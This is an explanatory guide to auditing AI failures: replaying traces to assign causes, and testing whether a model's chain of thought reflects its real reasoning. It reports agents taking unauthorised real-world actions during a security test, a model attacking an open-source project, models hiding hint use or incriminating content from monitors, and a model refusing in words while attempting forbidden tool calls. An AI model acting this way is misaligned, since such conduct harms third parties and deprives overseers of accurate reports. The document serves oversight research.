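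For several reasons, dividing 0.53 by 0.76 doesn't show that the cutoff was 70% to blame.

The shares cover only the steps the auditor chose to change. The outdated policy was still in the index, and in the removal test, taking it out of the small model's input cut the wrong answers from 40 in 50 to 4 in 50. Including the policy as a third factor would very probably reduce the shares assigned to the router and the cutoff, even though the router and cutoff themselves would be the same.

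The shares also depend on what the auditor substitutes for the original step. A substitute cutoff of six would still have excluded the current policy, which ranked seventh, so the cutoff's share would have been much lower. Substituting a different large model would have changed the router's share.

The shares also don't predict what a repair would achieve. If the company raises the cutoff and keeps the small model, the rate should fall by 0.50, to 0.30. Then sending the question to the large model would lower the rate by another 0.26. An engineer choosing between repairs should use the four measured rates and the cost of each change.

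Replaying the system cannot establish who was at fault. The router and the cutoff both worked as the company had configured them, but somebody chose the value of five, and somebody left the outdated policy in the index. Whether either person was careless depends on what they knew, what their job required and whether they could have foreseen the error. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal contribution from responsibility. If a manager had approved the cutoff after careful tests while an editor had ignored three requests to remove the old policy, the editor might deserve more of the blame, even though this calculation gives the old policy no share.

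As with passages, the number of runs grows quickly. Testing every combination of changes to all seven spans would take 6,400 runs, with 50 for each of the 128 combinations. CAR reduces this by sampling random orders in which to make the changes and following each order with its reverse. It measures the probabilities again for each order, because reusing them would make the results look more certain than they are. For one complaint, it is usually simpler to have a transcript judge pick two or three suspect spans and then replay every combination of those.

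### Testing an explanation for a real attack

Investigators of much more serious failures also need to separate causes from guesses. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI models' hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 such actions. Among other things, they set up accounts for people who didn't exist and tried to get harmful code accepted by an open-source project.

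The logs showed what the agents had done, but not fully why. The agents had been given internet access for what was supposed to be a test, and Axios reports that the researchers weren't sure how far an agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model behind the attack on the open-source project, acted only because it thought the target was part of the exercise, then telling it otherwise should have changed its behavior.

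In October 2026, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The explanation above is that the model attacked because nobody had told it that the target was real and had no connection to the test. To test this, an auditor could restore the run to a point before the attack in an isolated copy of the environment, add a statement of those two facts, and let the model continue many times. The auditor would run the same number of replays without the statement as a baseline. If the model attacked about as often either way, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

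Even then, the auditor wouldn't know whether the statement had changed the model's assumptions, because the model could treat it as one more detail of a fictional scenario.

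## Weighing the model's own account of its reasoning

Many traces contain a model's written reasons for choosing a tool, a source or an answer. Reading them takes much less work than running 50 replays. Suppose that span 06 of the burst-pipe run includes the reasoning the small model wrote before its draft, with the sentence "I checked the current policy, and the limit is $10,000." An auditor who believed this would look for an error in the current policy, which correctly lists the limit as $5,000.

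### Reasoning before an action and explanations afterwards

Many models write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem, before they answer or call a tool. They generate text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the question and the passages are also in the model's input, and they can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, although their reasoning never mentioned it.

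An explanation requested afterwards can't have affected the answer. If the auditor asks the small model why it quoted $10,000, the model reads the conversation and writes a new explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that such explanations can be coherent but misleading, partly because models tend to agree with the person asking. An auditor who asks "Did you use the outdated policy?" may get a yes for that reason alone.

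*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can fail to reflect the computation behind an answer. No single test detects all three.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes reasons to fit it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
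| The model needs the extra computation, but the words don't reflect it | Change or remove steps, and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

Reasoning can also mislead a reader even when it mentions the decisive factor. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to a source document. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so. When given what the paper calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its traces that the source was misinformation before departing from it. Anyone who read only the trace would see reasoning that looked responsible and could miss that the model had replaced the task with a different one.

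### The hint experiments

The best-known test for omissions is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

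Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used only weakly predicted its rate.

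How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. If a customer writes "you told me last week it was $10,000" and this sways the assistant's answer, its reasoning may well leave out the remark.

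These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. For hints that cited a Stanford professor's opinion, a method that accepted any mention of the opinion counted 97.3% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, while the Sonnet judge, which assessed whether the answer depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. An auditor who searches reasoning for a keyword counts mentions of a hint, which are much more common than statements that the model relied on it. Young also ran each hinted question only once per model, so some answers may have changed by chance.

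Customers see even less when they are shown only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the final answer mentioned it in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

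Newer models still follow hints without disclosing them. The forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* measured how often models did this and subtracted how often they gave the hinted answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5 with simple hints, but was almost zero with complex hints. This suggests that reasoning text is most informative when the model has to work something out. Copying a limit from a passage is easy, so the burst-pipe reasoning is probably less informative.

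Astra, a later OpenAI model, gives more cause for caution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, although the evidence that it can evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Davies and Bearman add that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of past models. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests.

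### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help others predict what a model will do. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

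gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because 20% of the errors (0.04/0.20) have been removed. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, each model's average gain was between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that an outside reader lacks.

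However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so these figures don't isolate explanations requested afterwards. They also expect hint tests to become uninformative as models improve, but the GPT-5.5 result suggests this hasn't happened yet.

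An auditor can test the explanation by turning it into a prediction. If the explanation is that the small model took $10,000 from the first passage, the model's answer should change when the auditor changes that figure to $9,000.

### Project Ariadne and the unchanged answer

Another approach is to alter the reasoning itself. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, had an agent based on GPT-4o answer a question, replaced its first reasoning step with a contradictory one, and let it continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity of the old and new answers from 0 to 1:

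faithfulness = 1 − similarity

Khanzadeh counted a violation when the reasoning changed substantially but the answer hardly did. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is largely "theatre" and that the answers come from what the model learned in training.

An unchanged answer isn't enough to show that the written reasoning had no effect. The agent wrote every step after the altered one itself, and Khanzadeh notes that it often spotted the contradiction and returned to its original view. In one run, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause global warming, yet it reached almost the same answer as before. If its next step explained why the denial was wrong, writing that explanation may have helped it return to its original view.

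Tests of whether a model relies on its written reasoning may partly measure the model's ability. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models, and the larger models lost much less accuracy. The paper itself finds that larger models follow their written steps more, so a model can apparently rely on its reasoning and still be good at correcting errors in it. The paper also cites a study in which one measure of faithfulness rose and fell so closely with accuracy that it may have been measuring ability.

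An auditor can separate these explanations by reading the new reasoning as well as the new answer. Suppose the small model's first step gives the limit as $10,000. The auditor changes it to $8,000 and lets the model continue 50 times, with these invented results:

| What the new reasoning does | Final figure | Runs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $8,000 | $8,000 | 12 | The answer depended on the step |
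| Corrects $8,000 after rereading the passage | $10,000 | 30 | The model checked the step against its input |
| Accepts $8,000 | $10,000 | 8 | The answer didn't depend on the step |

Khanzadeh's measure would count 38 violations, a rate of 76%, but only eight runs clearly show that the answer did not depend on the reasoning. The auditor could also alter every step that contains the figure, which would make a correction less likely.

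The size of the experiment is also unclear. Khanzadeh reports 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another. The rates of 92% and 96% for two separate categories can't both come from a total of 30 traces, because they would need at least 12 and 23 traces, or 35 in all. Khanzadeh also reports no unedited reruns, so some of the changed answers in mathematics may be ordinary variation.

### The case for reading the reasoning

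*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues that hard problems often force a model to write down its working. A model can do only a limited number of sequential computation steps per token, and some problems need a longer chain of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it when generating later tokens. In an idealised analysis that the paper cites, a model that can write enough intermediate tokens can carry out a computation of any length.

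METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It recommends treating a model's chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than a narrative of its reasoning. If the assistant had calculated a payout from a limit, a deductible and two earlier claims, its intermediate figures would probably be better evidence than the sentence about checking the policy.

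A model's account of its reasoning can still be useful even if it leaves something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests is only incompleteness. A model may mention only two of the three things that affected its answer, but an auditor can still test those two.

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to measure and improve faithfulness instead of assuming it. They distinguish it from validity, which means the steps are correct. If the small model wrote "the first passage gives $10,000, so I'll use that", the reasoning could be faithful and still lead to the wrong limit. An auditor can often check validity mechanically, for instance by redoing the arithmetic or replaying the tool calls.

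Training can make answers depend more on the written steps, but a gain on one measure may not carry over to others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared tests that edit the reasoning with tests that remove related knowledge from the model, and found that the two kinds of faithfulness these tests measure are related but asymmetric. Davies and Bearman also warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues the behaviour.

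### What reaches the log

The company may never receive the text that these studies examine. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking blocks", whose readable text is always a summary of the raw chain of thought. Many models leave that text empty by default. The reasoning itself comes back encrypted, so the company can store it and send it back but can't read it. An empty field is therefore not evidence that the model skipped reasoning.

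If a developer adds a "reasoning" field to the output of a model such as Claude Fable 5, the safety classifier may refuse the request under the category `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt. Developers can still request a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the model's actions.

The log can also contain reasoning that a later model never received. When another model takes over a conversation, Anthropic's API drops any thinking blocks that the new model can't read. For example, only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's blocks, so if Claude Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5.1, it doesn't receive them. An auditor who finds those blocks in the company's log might wrongly assume that Opus 4.8 used them.

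Saved blocks can also interfere with replays. For some accounts, Anthropic returns an error if anyone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block. The auditor can drop the block and resend the request, but the model then continues without that reasoning. Dropping the block from the unedited replays too ensures that the edit is the only difference between the two sets.

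Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. METR has already received some raw reasoning under agreed terms. An insurer is unlikely to get such access, but it can save the full reasoning text if it runs an open-weight model itself.

### The policy that the model never received

Suppose the insurer does run the small model itself, so span 06 contains the original reasoning. The retrieval log contradicts the sentence about checking the current policy, because it lists that policy among the passages the cutoff dropped. The saved input in span 06 doesn't include the policy either, and the input's length matches the recorded token count. The only tool call was the plan lookup, so the small model had no way to check the current policy during this run.

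The false sentence has at least two possible explanations. The model may have treated the outdated policy as current because nothing in the passage suggested otherwise. Or it may often write that it has checked something, whether or not it has. The auditor can remove the outdated policy from the input and count how many replays still include the claim. If 31 of 50 do, the phrase is mostly a habit, but if none do, the model was probably describing the outdated policy.

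Tool records deserve more weight than a model's text in other situations too. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found 219 cases in which a model refused a request in words but attempted the forbidden tool calls, even though its instructions reinforced the safety rules.

Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to compare each claim with a tool result before reporting progress and to state what it hasn't verified. This may prevent some false claims, but the insurer should still have software compare the reasoning with the trace. The software could flag any run whose reasoning describes checking a document that wasn't in the model's input.

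### What the text can be cited for

| Claim an auditor wants to make | What the reasoning text contributes |
|---|---|
| The model wrote these words before it acted | Direct evidence, if the log contains the original text. A summary shows only what the provider returned |
| A search or tool call took place | A reason to look for its span and result, which are the evidence |
| A passage that the reasoning mentions affected the answer | A hypothesis to test by changing the passage |
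| Something that the reasoning leaves out had no effect | Almost nothing, because models often omit hints that changed their answers |
| The answer is correct | Steps and sources to check |
| The model would act the same way in a similar case | A prediction to test, including when the explanation came afterwards |

In the burst-pipe audit, the auditor can report that the small model's reasoning includes a claim to have checked the current policy, and that this policy wasn't in the model's input. Until the replays are done, the auditor shouldn't report that the model mistook the outdated policy for the current one, because the reasoning and the retrieval log also fit another explanation.
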